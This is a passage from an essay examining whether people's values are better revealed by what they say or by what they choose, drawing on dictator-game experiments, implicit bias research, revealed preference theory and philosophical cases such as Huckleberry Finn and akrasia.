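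Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy*, reached a harsher conclusion from three dictator-game studies with 256 participants. In the first study, people's actions did not match what they said. In the second, people divided money differently depending on whether the division affected anyone's payoff. In the third, they would let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. Lönnqvist and colleagues infer that hypocrites do not deceive themselves, since someone who sincerely expected to obey the coin would not need to be able to fudge the result. That is hard to reconcile with the 495 people who accepted a binding randomiser. However, those people were assigning tasks after a reminder about fairness, while the dictator-game participants were dividing money without one, and either difference could matter.

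Lönnqvist and colleagues also found that people who valued conformity were more likely to be hypocritical, while people who valued universalism, roughly a concern for everyone's welfare, were more likely to act in line with what they had said. Two people can both endorse equal shares, one because it is expected and the other because they care about it. Psychologists usually measure such values with questionnaires, so although a statement about fairness did not show who would keep to it, other statements by the same people helped predict this.

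Not every study finds that people are fairer when no money is at stake. Brañas-Garza (2024), in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, compared hypothetical dictator games with paid ones and found no significant difference in average giving. Hypothetical choices clustered more closely around an equal split, but purely selfish choices were no less common, and very generous ones were more common when money was at stake. For simple divisions of money, what people say they would do may therefore be a reasonable guide to a group's average behaviour, but this does not show that each person does what they said they would.

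Sie objects instead that Batson's participants may not have done anything wrong. Someone who spots a valuable bracelet while helping a stranger pick up spilled groceries does not owe an equal chance at it to a person who arrives a moment later. If two helpers spot it together, each can plausibly claim it. The participant who gets to assign the tasks resembles the lone finder in some ways, but the experimenter's talk of fairness suggests that the other person has an equal claim. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* similarly argues that Batson's team overlooked one of two kinds of moral norm and so mistook moral conduct for selfishness. If a coin flip is admirable but not required, a participant can sincerely call it the most moral choice and still decline to flip the coin. People often praise generosity in the same way, without implying that it is required, but a manager who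 says that equal contributors should receive equal pay is stating an obligation to them.

These experiments give some support to the first premise in the case of fairness, since many people departed from a standard they had accepted for the same decision. But like LaPiere's visits, they mainly show a gap between what people say and do as a group, not how well one person's attitude to fairness predicts how that person will act.

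### Measuring prejudice without asking about it

Despite the poor record of the early disguised measures, psychologists kept looking for measures that do not depend on what people say. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998 to measure how quickly and accurately people sort words or pictures into categories. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a participant might first give one response to young faces and good words, and another to elderly faces and bad words. The pairings then switch, so that young goes with bad and elderly with good. Someone who is faster with the first arrangement is taken to associate good things more strongly with youth than with old age.

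The score does not record what participants endorse or how they allocate resources. Researchers compare it with behaviour, such as how far a participant sits from a black person or whom a human resources manager invites to interview, to find out whether it is related to conduct. They have since given versions of the test to language models, which are a separate matter.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test (2009)*, a meta-analysis of 122 research reports by Greenwald and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or bodily reactions. Self-reports had a higher average correlation, 0.361, but their correlations varied much more and were weaker on socially sensitive topics. This suggests that people distort their answers about race, for instance, more than their answers about less sensitive topics.

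*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) looked only at race and ethnicity and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It said that the IAT gives "little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than explicit measures do. Replication Index, a website critical of the test, quotes this passage in *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT* (2019) and traces a decline in the test's estimated correlation with behaviour, from 0.39 in 2001 to 0.148 in Oswald and colleagues' review and 0.097 in the data of Kurdi and colleagues. The last two correlations account for about 2 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

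Defenders of the test reply that small effects can still matter when the same people suffer them repeatedly (Greenwald, 2015). A slight disadvantage in every job application could add up to a large one over a career, but that does not make the score a reliable guide to one manager's conduct.

Kurdi and colleagues pooled 217 reports covering 36,071 participants and found that the correlation between implicit measures and behaviour depended heavily on a study's methods. The mean correlation was 0.37 in studies where the behaviour closely matched what the test measured and the design was otherwise strong, and 0.02 in studies that scored low on the same features. These two figures are based on only 13 and 6 results respectively, and most studies in the field had far too few participants. When Kurdi and colleagues estimated how much implicit and explicit measures each contributed separately to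 predicting behaviour, the coefficients were 0.14 and 0.11, so each adds a little to the other. This is poor evidence that a hidden attitude governs people's conduct while they say something else, because implicit measures improve the prediction so little.

### Whether one allocation predicts another

So far, behaviour has been the standard for judging people's words, but their allocations can also be inconsistent with one another. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, showed how easily the amount people give can change. Every participant started with $5, and the dictator received another $5. In the basic version, the dictator could give the recipient any part of the extra $5. In other versions, the dictator could instead take money from the recipient, and in the last of these, both players first earned their money by spending half an hour preparing a charity's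 mailings.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Mean amount passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Most students looked generous in the basic version. But when they could also take up to $5 from the recipient, only five of 50 gave anything, and recipients lost on average about half of their original $5. The students were not simply selfish, though. When the money had been earned, 66 per cent neither gave nor took, although they could have left the recipient with nothing.

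List speculates that the available options change what seems to be expected of dictators. Once taking is possible, giving nothing looks restrained instead of mean, and a dictator who takes only part of the money can still avoid looking entirely selfish. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* reviews similar evidence that people give less when others cannot observe them or do not expect them to give, and connects it to Batson's account. *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving (2013)* reports no giving in a dictator game outside the laboratory. The earlier disagreement over Engel's meta-analysis suggests that the size of the effect of a taking option is less certain than List's 167 dictators alone might imply.

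Different people played List's four versions, so the results do not show whether the most generous person in one would also be the most generous in another. To find that out, researchers have to follow the same people from one situation to the next, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez did in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019). Their 2015 working paper describes the experiment, in which 363 people came to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of the same week. On the second day they played seven games about sharing, trust and cooperation, including the dictator game with £10. On the third they received £30 in notes and coins for taking part. As each person left, a research assistant outside made one of five requests: to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

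Most people helped with the boxes (88 per cent) and lent their phones (70 per cent), while between 33 and 58 per cent gave money, depending on the cause. Their choices in the games hardly predicted any of this. Of 48 correlations between the games and conduct outside, only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce two or three. People were fairly consistent within the laboratory, where most correlations between decisions in different games were significant and six exceeded 0.4. The games therefore did measure something about the participants, but it did not seem to carry over to their behaviour outside the laboratory.

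The experiment could easily have missed weak relations. Only 44 to 73 people faced each request, and with 50 people a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant. The wider literature suggests that the relation is weak but not zero. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the meta-analysis in the 2019 paper found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and field behaviour, with about 40 per cent of the correlations significant. That average is no stronger than the weak correlations that made Wicker doubt that attitudes predict behaviour.

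A defender of the games could object that carrying boxes is a poor test of how fairly a person divides money. Economists have not agreed on what a good test would be. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) examined 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 linked the games to situations outside the laboratory, ranging from bargaining within couples to charity, taxation and tipping. They warn that researchers can dismiss a failed prediction by saying the game was never about that behaviour, and explain a successful one by finding an analogy afterwards.

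Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested how much a closer match helps. Participants played one or two of four versions of the dictator game. The researchers then arranged for each participant to meet someone collecting for charity on the way out of a later session. Some weeks later, the same people received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they pursued it.

| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donating | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
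|---|---|---|
| Another participant receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives the money | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| The same, but the dictator has earned the money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came when people played with money they had earned. But by the last version, the game was almost the same act as the one it predicted, since in both, someone with a bucket asks for a charity donation from a person who has just been paid. The correlation of 0.65 shows that people behave consistently when a situation is nearly repeated, much as attitudes to a specific act predict that act. The game did not help predict volunteering. Even outside the laboratory, donating and interest in volunteering correlated at only 0.02 across 366 people, though both are ways of helping a charity.

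The same study offers a rare comparison of how well allocations and self-reports predict the same act, in this case a donation. Participants divided €5 with another student in a standard dictator game and completed questionnaires on their personality and on four aspects of empathy. The personality answers accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in donations, the empathy answers for 3 per cent and the dictator game for 4 per cent, so the allocations predicted donations about as well as either set of self-reports.

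Adding up many acts also improves predictions from allocations, as it did for attitudes. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, tracked people's helpful acts every day for two weeks and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions became much better as the researchers combined more rounds and more acts. So people may well have general tendencies to share and help, but one division of money is a noisy measure of them.

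When a person's allocations conflict with each other, it is harder to let conduct overrule words, because someone first has to decide which conduct to trust. Suppose a student says that people should share a windfall. She would pass on $2 when she can only give, but would take $3 when she can also take. The second allocation contradicts her words, but the first agrees with them. To say that the second shows what she really values, we would need some reason to trust it over the first other than its being an allocation, since both are.

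## What economists infer from choices

Economists would not necessarily see a contradiction between the student's two divisions. She cannot take money in the first, so she never turns down taking $3 in order to give $2. Someone who liked taking $3 best and giving $2 second best would choose exactly as she does, though that ranking is odd because it puts giving nothing below both. Her choices would be contradictory if she had the same two options on two occasions and picked a different one each time. The doctrine of revealed preference grew out of that requirement.

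### From pleasure to consistency

Economists of the 1870s explained purchases in terms of utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure. Hands describes in *The Road to Rationalization* how later economists gradually removed feelings from the theory. By the mid-twentieth century, the standard theory kept only an ordering of preferences, in which a consumer prefers tea to coffee but not by any particular amount.

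An ordering is still something in the consumer's head. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out that economists had stopped claiming to know by introspection how utility behaves, and that many people would deny they could know how indifference between goods behaves either. Even much of the newest analysis, he complained, showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from choices instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same price or less, she reveals a preference for the first. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, she cannot reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

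Scholars disagree about whether Samuelson wanted to eliminate preference and utility from economics. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, writes that he wanted to remove every reference to supposedly unobservable things such as these. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds this misleading, because Samuelson favoured a theory of ordered preferences from about the middle of 1938. Beck observes that a programme for eliminating utility ended up producing tools for deriving it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger axiom of consistent choice has the same consequences for demand as an ordering of preferences, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

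### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson’s Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give the modern version. Write pᵗ for the prices on occasion t, xᵗ for the bundle of goods the person then chose, and pᵗx for what another bundle x would have cost at those prices. She directly reveals a preference for xᵗ over x if

pᵗxᵗ ≥ pᵗx,

which means that x would have cost no more than what she bought. Preferences can also form a chain. If she chose x¹ when she could afford x², and x² when she could afford x³, she has indirectly revealed a preference for x¹ over x³, even if she never faced those two together. Let R stand for a preference that she reveals in either way. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is then

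if xᵗ R xˢ, then pˢxˢ ≤ pˢxᵗ.

Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), someone who has revealed a preference for one bundle over another must not choose the second when the first is strictly cheaper. If she did, she could have had a bundle she likes at least as much and kept some money. GARP also covers preferences revealed through a chain of choices, so it rules out picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Samuelson's weak axiom does not always rule out such cycles, because it compares only pairs of bundles.

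Afriat's theorem connects this test to utility. A utility function rationalises a list of choices if each chosen bundle scores at least as high as everything else the person could then afford. Afriat proved that, for a finite list of choices from ordinary budgets, such a function exists if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. The function must be one under which some small change always makes things better, since a person indifferent to everything could choose anything at all. An equivalent condition is that one can find a number Uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for every occasion such that, for every pair of occasions,

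Uˢ − Uᵗ ≤ λᵗpᵗ(xˢ − xᵗ).

Uᵗ can be read as the utility of the bundle chosen on occasion t, and λᵗ as the extra utility one more unit of money would have brought.

### A chooser who fails the test

Nothing in the theorem requires the goods to be groceries. In a dictator game they can be money for oneself and money for the other person, and the price of the second good is what the dictator gives up for each unit the other receives. Suppose one chooser makes these two decisions:

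| Decision | Units available | Cost of giving one unit | Chosen bundle | Cost of the bundle chosen in the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 1 | A: keep 50, give 10 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Second | 80 | 2 | B: keep 20, give 30 | 50 + (2 × 10) = 70 |

When she chose A, she could have had B with 10 units to spare, and when she chose B, she could have had A with 10 to spare. If she always prefers more money for either person, her first choice means that she ranks A above B, and her second means that she ranks B above A. No stable utility function that increases in both payoffs can therefore produce both choices. Afriat's inequalities give the same result. They require U(B) − U(A) ≤ −10λ₁ and U(A) − U(B) ≤ −10λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −10(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

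Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how bad a violation is. It is roughly the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget to make the contradiction disappear. Here the fraction is 0.875, because below that the second budget falls under 70 units and the chooser can no longer afford A. Researchers often follow Hal Varian in treating anything below 0.95 as a serious violation.

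The chooser fails GARP because her choices are inconsistent, even though she gave something away both times. A dictator who kept all 60 units and then all 80 would pass. The test can show that a set of allocations is consistent, but not that it is fair.

### How consistent people's giving is

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 economics students. Most students made eight decisions, and 34 made eleven. In each decision, the student split a set of 40 to 100 tokens with an anonymous other person. In one, 60 tokens were worth 1 point each if the student kept them and 2 points each if she passed them on. Across decisions, the student had to give up between a quarter of a point and four points for each point the other person received. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one decision, chosen at random.

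Eighteen students violated GARP at least once. For 14 of them, the tiniest change in a choice would have removed the violation, and only three scored below 0.95 on Afriat's index. Andreoni and Miller therefore count over 98 per cent of the students as consistent with maximising a utility function.

Students may pass a test of consistency because the test is easy. "Giving According to GARP" therefore compares students with 50,000 simulated choosers who picked at random. Over eight decisions, 78 per cent of the simulated choosers violated the axioms of revealed preference, compared with 13 of 142 students. Over eleven decisions, 95 per cent of the simulated choosers did so, compared with five of 34 students. The students as a group were clearly not choosing at random. The evidence about any one student is weaker, since about one random chooser in five would also get through eight decisions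 without a violation. Participants did much worse in an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel, in which 95 per cent violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) when choosing among eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games.

Since the choices were consistent, Andreoni and Miller could ask what the students were maximising. The answers differed a great deal. Forty kept everything. Twenty-five always equalised the two payoffs, which for two people is the maximin rule. Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, which maximises total welfare. These three rules describe 43 per cent of the students exactly. Andreoni and Miller sorted the others by the rule they came closest to and fitted to each group a function of the form

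U = (a·s^ρ + (1 − a)·o^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where s is the chooser's payoff, o is the other person's, a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff and ρ governs how readily she trades one payoff for the other. Applying their estimates to the two budgets of the worked example gives the following bundles.

| Type | Share of students | 60 units, giving costs 1 | 80 units, giving costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 23% | keep 60, give 0 | keep 80, give 0 |
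| Equal payoffs | 14% | keep 30, give 30 | keep 27, give 27 |
| Largest total | 6% | any split | keep 80, give 0 |
| Nearly selfish | 24% | keep 57, give 3 | keep 79, give 1 |
| Nearly equal payoffs | 16% | keep 37, give 23 | keep 46, give 17 |
| Nearly largest total | 16% | keep 43, give 17 | keep 73, give 4 |

No type gives more in the second case than it could have given in the first, whereas the chooser in the example went from 10 to 30. The table also shows why a single allocation is hard to interpret. Someone who keeps all 80 units when giving is expensive may be selfish, or may want the largest total and be ready to give everything away when giving is cheap. Researchers can tell these two motives apart only by changing the price of giving.

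A utility function that increases in both people's payoffs cannot describe every participant. The 34 students in the last session also faced fixed divisions of tokens, where they could choose only how much each token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Eight of them chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when the other person held more tokens, giving up some of their own money to reduce the other person's earnings.

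Subjects made all these decisions in one format and within about an hour. Andreoni and Miller expect preferences to shift with anonymity, framing and the rules of a game, and List found such a shift when he let dictators take money. People can therefore respond consistently to changes in the price of giving without being consistent across situations.

### Three claims under one name

People use "revealed preference" for at least three claims. The weakest is that a person's choices can be described as if she were maximising a utility function. GARP tests this claim, and the choices of Andreoni and Miller's students were largely consistent with it. The claim implies nothing about motives, since a clerk ordered to equalise every pair of payoffs would satisfy GARP as well as the 25 students who freely chose to equalise them.

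A second claim, which hardly anyone denies, is that choices are evidence of preferences. Beck discusses a much stronger claim, that choices are the only evidence economists should consider, which would exclude verbal reports and psychological findings. The evidential reading of the second premise lies between these two claims. It ranks choices above statements as evidence, which requires a justification that neither GARP nor Afriat's theorem provides.

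The boldest claim is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this kind of view behaviourism. They contrast it with mentalism, which holds that preferences are as real as the electrons physicists infer from their effects. An obvious difficulty for behaviourism is that economists use preferences to explain choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish is the same as choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing.

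Behaviourists can limit their claim to economics. In Beck's example, an economist who tells a waiter that she prefers red wine is describing her state of mind, but at work she uses "prefer" only for patterns of choice. Limiting the claim this way makes it coherent but less useful for deciding what anyone values. If "preference" is a technical term for what people choose, then allocations reveal preferences by definition, but it remains open whether they reveal a commitment to fairness.

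### Choices and beliefs

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he accepts that economic theories must be testable but denies that economists must therefore avoid referring to subjective states. The main difficulty is that a choice depends on the chooser's beliefs as well as her desires. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from this that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later food choices poorly.

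Mistaken beliefs can also make a consistent person look inconsistent. If the chooser in the worked example misread the second decision, she might have thought that each unit she gave up would bring the other person two. She gave up 60 units, so she would have believed she was choosing 20 for herself and 120 for the other person. That bundle would have required 140 units in the first decision, when she had only 60, so she had never turned it down. Her two choices as she understood them therefore satisfy GARP. An observer who knew only the true exchange rates would mistake her misreading for a contradiction in her preferences.

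A choice can also suggest a preference that the person doesn't have. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) considers a person who accepts worse odds to bet that a coin will land differently from its last few flips. It is far more plausible that she wants money and wrongly believes the other side is "due" than that she has a taste for alternating coins.

Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the objection shows only that an economist needs to know which options an agent thinks she is choosing between. Once the economist describes the options that way, preferences can still be patterns of choice among them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, likewise allow that the way a decision maker perceives an object need not be objective. This rescues a form of the theory but makes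 it depend on people's reports. Sam chose "what looked like avocado cream" rather than wasabi, and usually the easiest way to learn how things looked to Sam is to ask. If economists need such reports to identify people's choices, they can't consistently dismiss them as evidence.

### Menus and commitments

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the idea that consistency is a property of choices alone. Ian Little, quoted by Sen in a passage that Martins reproduces, had called Samuelson's approach "scientifically more respectable" because it could explain consistent behaviour by behaviour alone. Sen answered in a 1973 lecture, *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who stay silent on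 principle behave as if each cared about the other's sentence, so if each cared only about their own, their choices would not reveal it.

*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* compares Sen's best-known example of menu-dependent choice with the weak axiom of revealed preference. A guest who sees one apple left on the table, with other guests around, takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She therefore chooses nothing over an apple when there is one apple, and an apple over nothing when there are two, which the axiom forbids. Her choices still make sense, because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one.

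A defender can remove the contradiction by redescribing the options, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different things. Thoma treats someone who drinks coffee on a quiet day and tea before an important meeting in a similar way. But any two choices differ in some respect, so an economist who may always appeal to a difference will never find anyone inconsistent, and no choices will ever violate GARP. The economist has to judge which differences matter, because the choices alone don't determine this. For divisions of money that judgement is often contestable, as it is for List's suggestion that giving nothing means something different once taking is possible.

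In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy if somebody else's welfare affects her own, so that helping them makes her feel better. She acts from commitment if she does what she thinks is right even though another option would leave her better off. Some of the 25 students who always equalised payoffs may have been glad that the other person got money, while others may have wanted it for themselves but followed a rule, and the same utility function fits both groups.

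Economists had used a single preference ordering to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks ought to happen. Sen thought that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", even if their choices were consistent. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains his solution. John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one personal and one ethical, but no way to choose between them when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank the orderings themselves. A player who keeps all the money in a dictator game acts on a selfish ordering, but she may still rank an egalitarian ordering above it, as the one she would rather act on. Her allocation reveals the selfish ordering, but one would probably have to listen to what she says to learn how she ranks the two.

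Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that the contemporary theory escapes part of Sen's criticism. An economist can forecast the demand for apples without knowing why people choose them. But Hédoin thinks the criticism still holds outside consumer choice and markets, especially where people's preferences are incomplete or agency operates at more than one level. Most questions about fairness are of this kind.

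### Defaults, complexity and inattention

Even people with true beliefs and simple motives make choices they would not endorse. Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian argued in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008) that several conditions, including passive choice and complexity, make choices more likely to diverge from a person's real interests. An employee who stays in her employer's default pension plan for ten years may have judged it best, or may never have considered the alternatives. Her choices are equally consistent in both cases, so a consistency test cannot distinguish them.

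Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, add inattention and weak self-control to the reasons choices can misrepresent what people value. Their example is people who regard life as priceless but fail to wear a seatbelt. A strict behaviourist could say that these people prefer not to wear one, but only in the technical sense of "prefer". A government deciding how much to spend on road safety wants to know how much people value staying alive, and it would be strange to infer from an unfastened seatbelt that they hardly mind dying.

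### Asking where nobody can buy

For decisions about health and safety, economists often rely on stated preferences, because the choices they would need to observe do not exist or are hard to interpret. Nobody buys an extra year of life at a posted price. Dangerous jobs pay more, but the extra pay is not a reliable measure of how much people value safety, because these jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and people are bad at weighing tiny changes in the risk of death.

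Abdel Haq and colleagues showed Americans pairs of written life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" They varied income, age at death, hardship at work and other features independently to estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The choices were hypothetical, but unlike the labour market, the survey gave people clear options and varied the trade-offs by design.

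The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and prompted it to answer as a person would. They found that its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. They treat the model's choices as information about human preferences rather than as its own preferences.

People may rate relationships above income and then take the better-paid job. Abdel Haq and colleagues do not assume that the job shows what those people really want. They consider revealed-preference methods "not automatically superior" to stated-preference ones, and think which is better depends on how well people understood the choice and how well they understood the question. This assessment bears directly on the second premise.

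### When a choice is good evidence

The objections leave room for choices to count as evidence of preference, under five conditions.

1. The person knows what the options are. An employee who has never heard of the other pension plans has not turned them down.
2. Her beliefs about the consequences are correct. Otherwise the choice may show a misread price or a jar of wasabi.
3. The consequences are real, and she expects them to be, although Brañas-Garza found that this made little difference to average giving in dictator games.
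4. The preference is stable, so that she would choose the same way again in the same circumstances.
5. Irrelevant features of the presentation, such as the order of the options or which one is the default, make no difference. This requires a prior judgement about what is irrelevant. The number of apples on the table is not.

Andreoni and Miller's students meet the first three conditions fairly well. They had the options in writing, a calculator to work out the payoffs, and money at stake. Their consistency over eight or eleven prices is some evidence of stability, though only within a single session. The experiment did not test the fifth condition, because the wording hardly changed from one decision to the next. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a language model's allocations meet the five conditions.

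Meeting all five would show which of the divisions on offer a person prefers, but not whether she chose it from sympathy, from commitment or because somebody had told her to.

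## Whether a person's values are what they endorse or what they do

On the constitutive reading of the second premise, people's values consist in what they freely do, so their motives make no difference to what they value. Three hard cases from philosophy test this reading. Juliet argues for equality but does not practise it. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to betray a friend but does not. A third person breaks a standard they hold and regrets it. If the reading is right, their actions should be enough to tell us what they value.

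### Juliet

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence, sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, and finds racial discrimination odious. Yet on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. A good essay surprises her more when a black student wrote it, although her black students write good essays as often as the others do, and this bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is clever than she does for other applicants. She may know she is biased and try to make up for it.

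Schwitzgebel thinks neither yes nor no is quite the right answer to whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. He treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions to say, do, infer and feel certain things, and Juliet has only some of those that go with believing in equality. He compares her to a computer that rarely crashes except after a print job. It is stable enough for a child who wants to play games, but not for a friend who wants to print a dissertation. "She believes in equality" is a fair answer for someone wondering which side Juliet will take in a debate, and "she doesn't" is fair advice from one black student to another who is thinking of taking her class. A careful description has to say how she reacts in different circumstances.

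Another view is that Juliet does believe in equality, but something other than belief produces her reactions. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, calls this state "alief" and considers it more primitive than belief. Gendler's *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* describes it roughly as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. A man standing on a glass floor high above the ground may firmly believe that it will hold him, but tremble because of his alief. Juliet would then have egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. Gendler separates the two mainly because beliefs respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits do.

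Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is exaggerated. Habits can respond to evidence, since someone who starts using a different car park may soon turn the right way on leaving the office without thinking about it. He also suspects that many liberals would be slow to change their minds about race and intelligence if the evidence turned against their views. Brownstein and Madva (2012), in *The normativity of automaticity*, find the idea of alief promising but agree that Gendler exaggerates how little aliefs respond to norms. The man's fear of the glass floor also affects little else he thinks or does, while Juliet's bias affects her judgements of many particular essays and applicants, and a term's grades are hard to dismiss as a reflex.

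The case gives the constitutive reading some support. Schwitzgebel would attribute the racist belief to Juliet if he had to choose, because it fits her daily behaviour better. He declines to choose because her conduct towards students doesn't show how she reasons or what she would defend. He also argues, on openly practical grounds, that if sincere judgement were enough for belief, we could too easily think ourselves free of prejudice. This is a reason to use the word "believe" in a certain way, and someone with different concerns might reasonably use it differently.

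He gives the same answer, "kind of," to whether he really believes that family matters more than work. He says he values family more, but he leaves home early, comes back late and lets his mind wander on family holidays.

### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is a boy from slave-owning Missouri who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows regards helping Jim as stealing from his owner, Miss Watson, and Huck never questions this. He paddles off to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck says the man is white. He then blames himself for being too weak to do right. If values were simply what people endorse, Huck would value Miss Watson's property more than Jim's freedom, but few readers believe he does.

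Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's arguments all favour betraying Jim, since Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck. He has only his feelings against doing it, but he acts on them. Bennett does not conclude that feelings should always win. He also describes a mother whose sick child clings to her and screams when she tries to hand him to a doctor. If she gave in, she would be acting on sympathy against her own judgement, as Huck does. Yet we would hardly infer that she does not value her child's health. So when people's conduct conflicts with their judgement, we cannot always rely on their conduct to tell us what they value.

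In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly gives a reason to trust Huck's conduct in particular. On her interpretation, living and talking with Jim has led Huck to see him as a person, though Huck never reflects on it. He finds himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in his society. Huck helps Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes helping him right, so Huck acts for a moral reason without recognising it as one. Arpaly also gives a more everyday example, a student who carries *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping classmates.

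Arpaly's account favours Huck's conduct but not the constitutive reading, because the account depends on why people act. She discusses Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices only because a reputation for honesty is profitable. His prices are the same as a fair grocer's, but he doesn't care about fairness. A defender of the constitutive reading could reply that he would charge differently if cheating paid. But Arpaly also imagines a world where the profit motive reliably produces right actions, and even there it seems an accident that the grocer acts well.

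How much a person cares also matters. According to Arpaly, the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels had frequent moments of compassion for the regime's victims, which he considered weakness and easily overcame. If one evening he were too tired to resist and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, he would, like Huck, be doing the right thing against his own judgement. But his compassion would prevail only because he was exhausted, while Huck's concern for Jim is strong enough to override his principles on its own.

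Huck's words and conduct may not conflict, however. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, cites a line that Twain added for public readings in the 1890s, in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Huck also knows that he and Jim trust each other, which gives him some reason to think that protecting Jim is good. If so, he is torn between two moral demands and partly endorses what he does. *Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* similarly objects that Arpaly confuses unknowing responsiveness to moral reasons with an incomplete commitment to principles. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on interpreting Twain correctly. That is fair, since the example of the student with the novel would serve as well. But Holton doubts that there are realistic cases of people acting for moral reasons while wholly unaware of it. Without such cases,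 Huck is weaker evidence that conduct can reveal a value the person does not endorse at all.

### The person who gives in

Suppose a human manager believes in equal pay but gives a friend $60 of a $100 bonus and an equal contributor $40, then regrets it. Philosophers call this akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best, and often translate the word as "weakness of will". Holton distinguishes the two, taking weakness of will in ordinary English to mean abandoning a resolution without good reason. The manager shows akrasia, but also shows weakness of will in Holton's sense only if they had resolved to stop favouring the friend.

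The constitutive reading has trouble describing this manager. If values consist in conduct, people can never act against their values, because whatever they do shows what the values are. One unequal bonus among ten equal ones need not count for much, since the reading defines values by regular patterns of conduct, but this doesn't help with people who fail to act on their values every time.

### Values as what a person endorses

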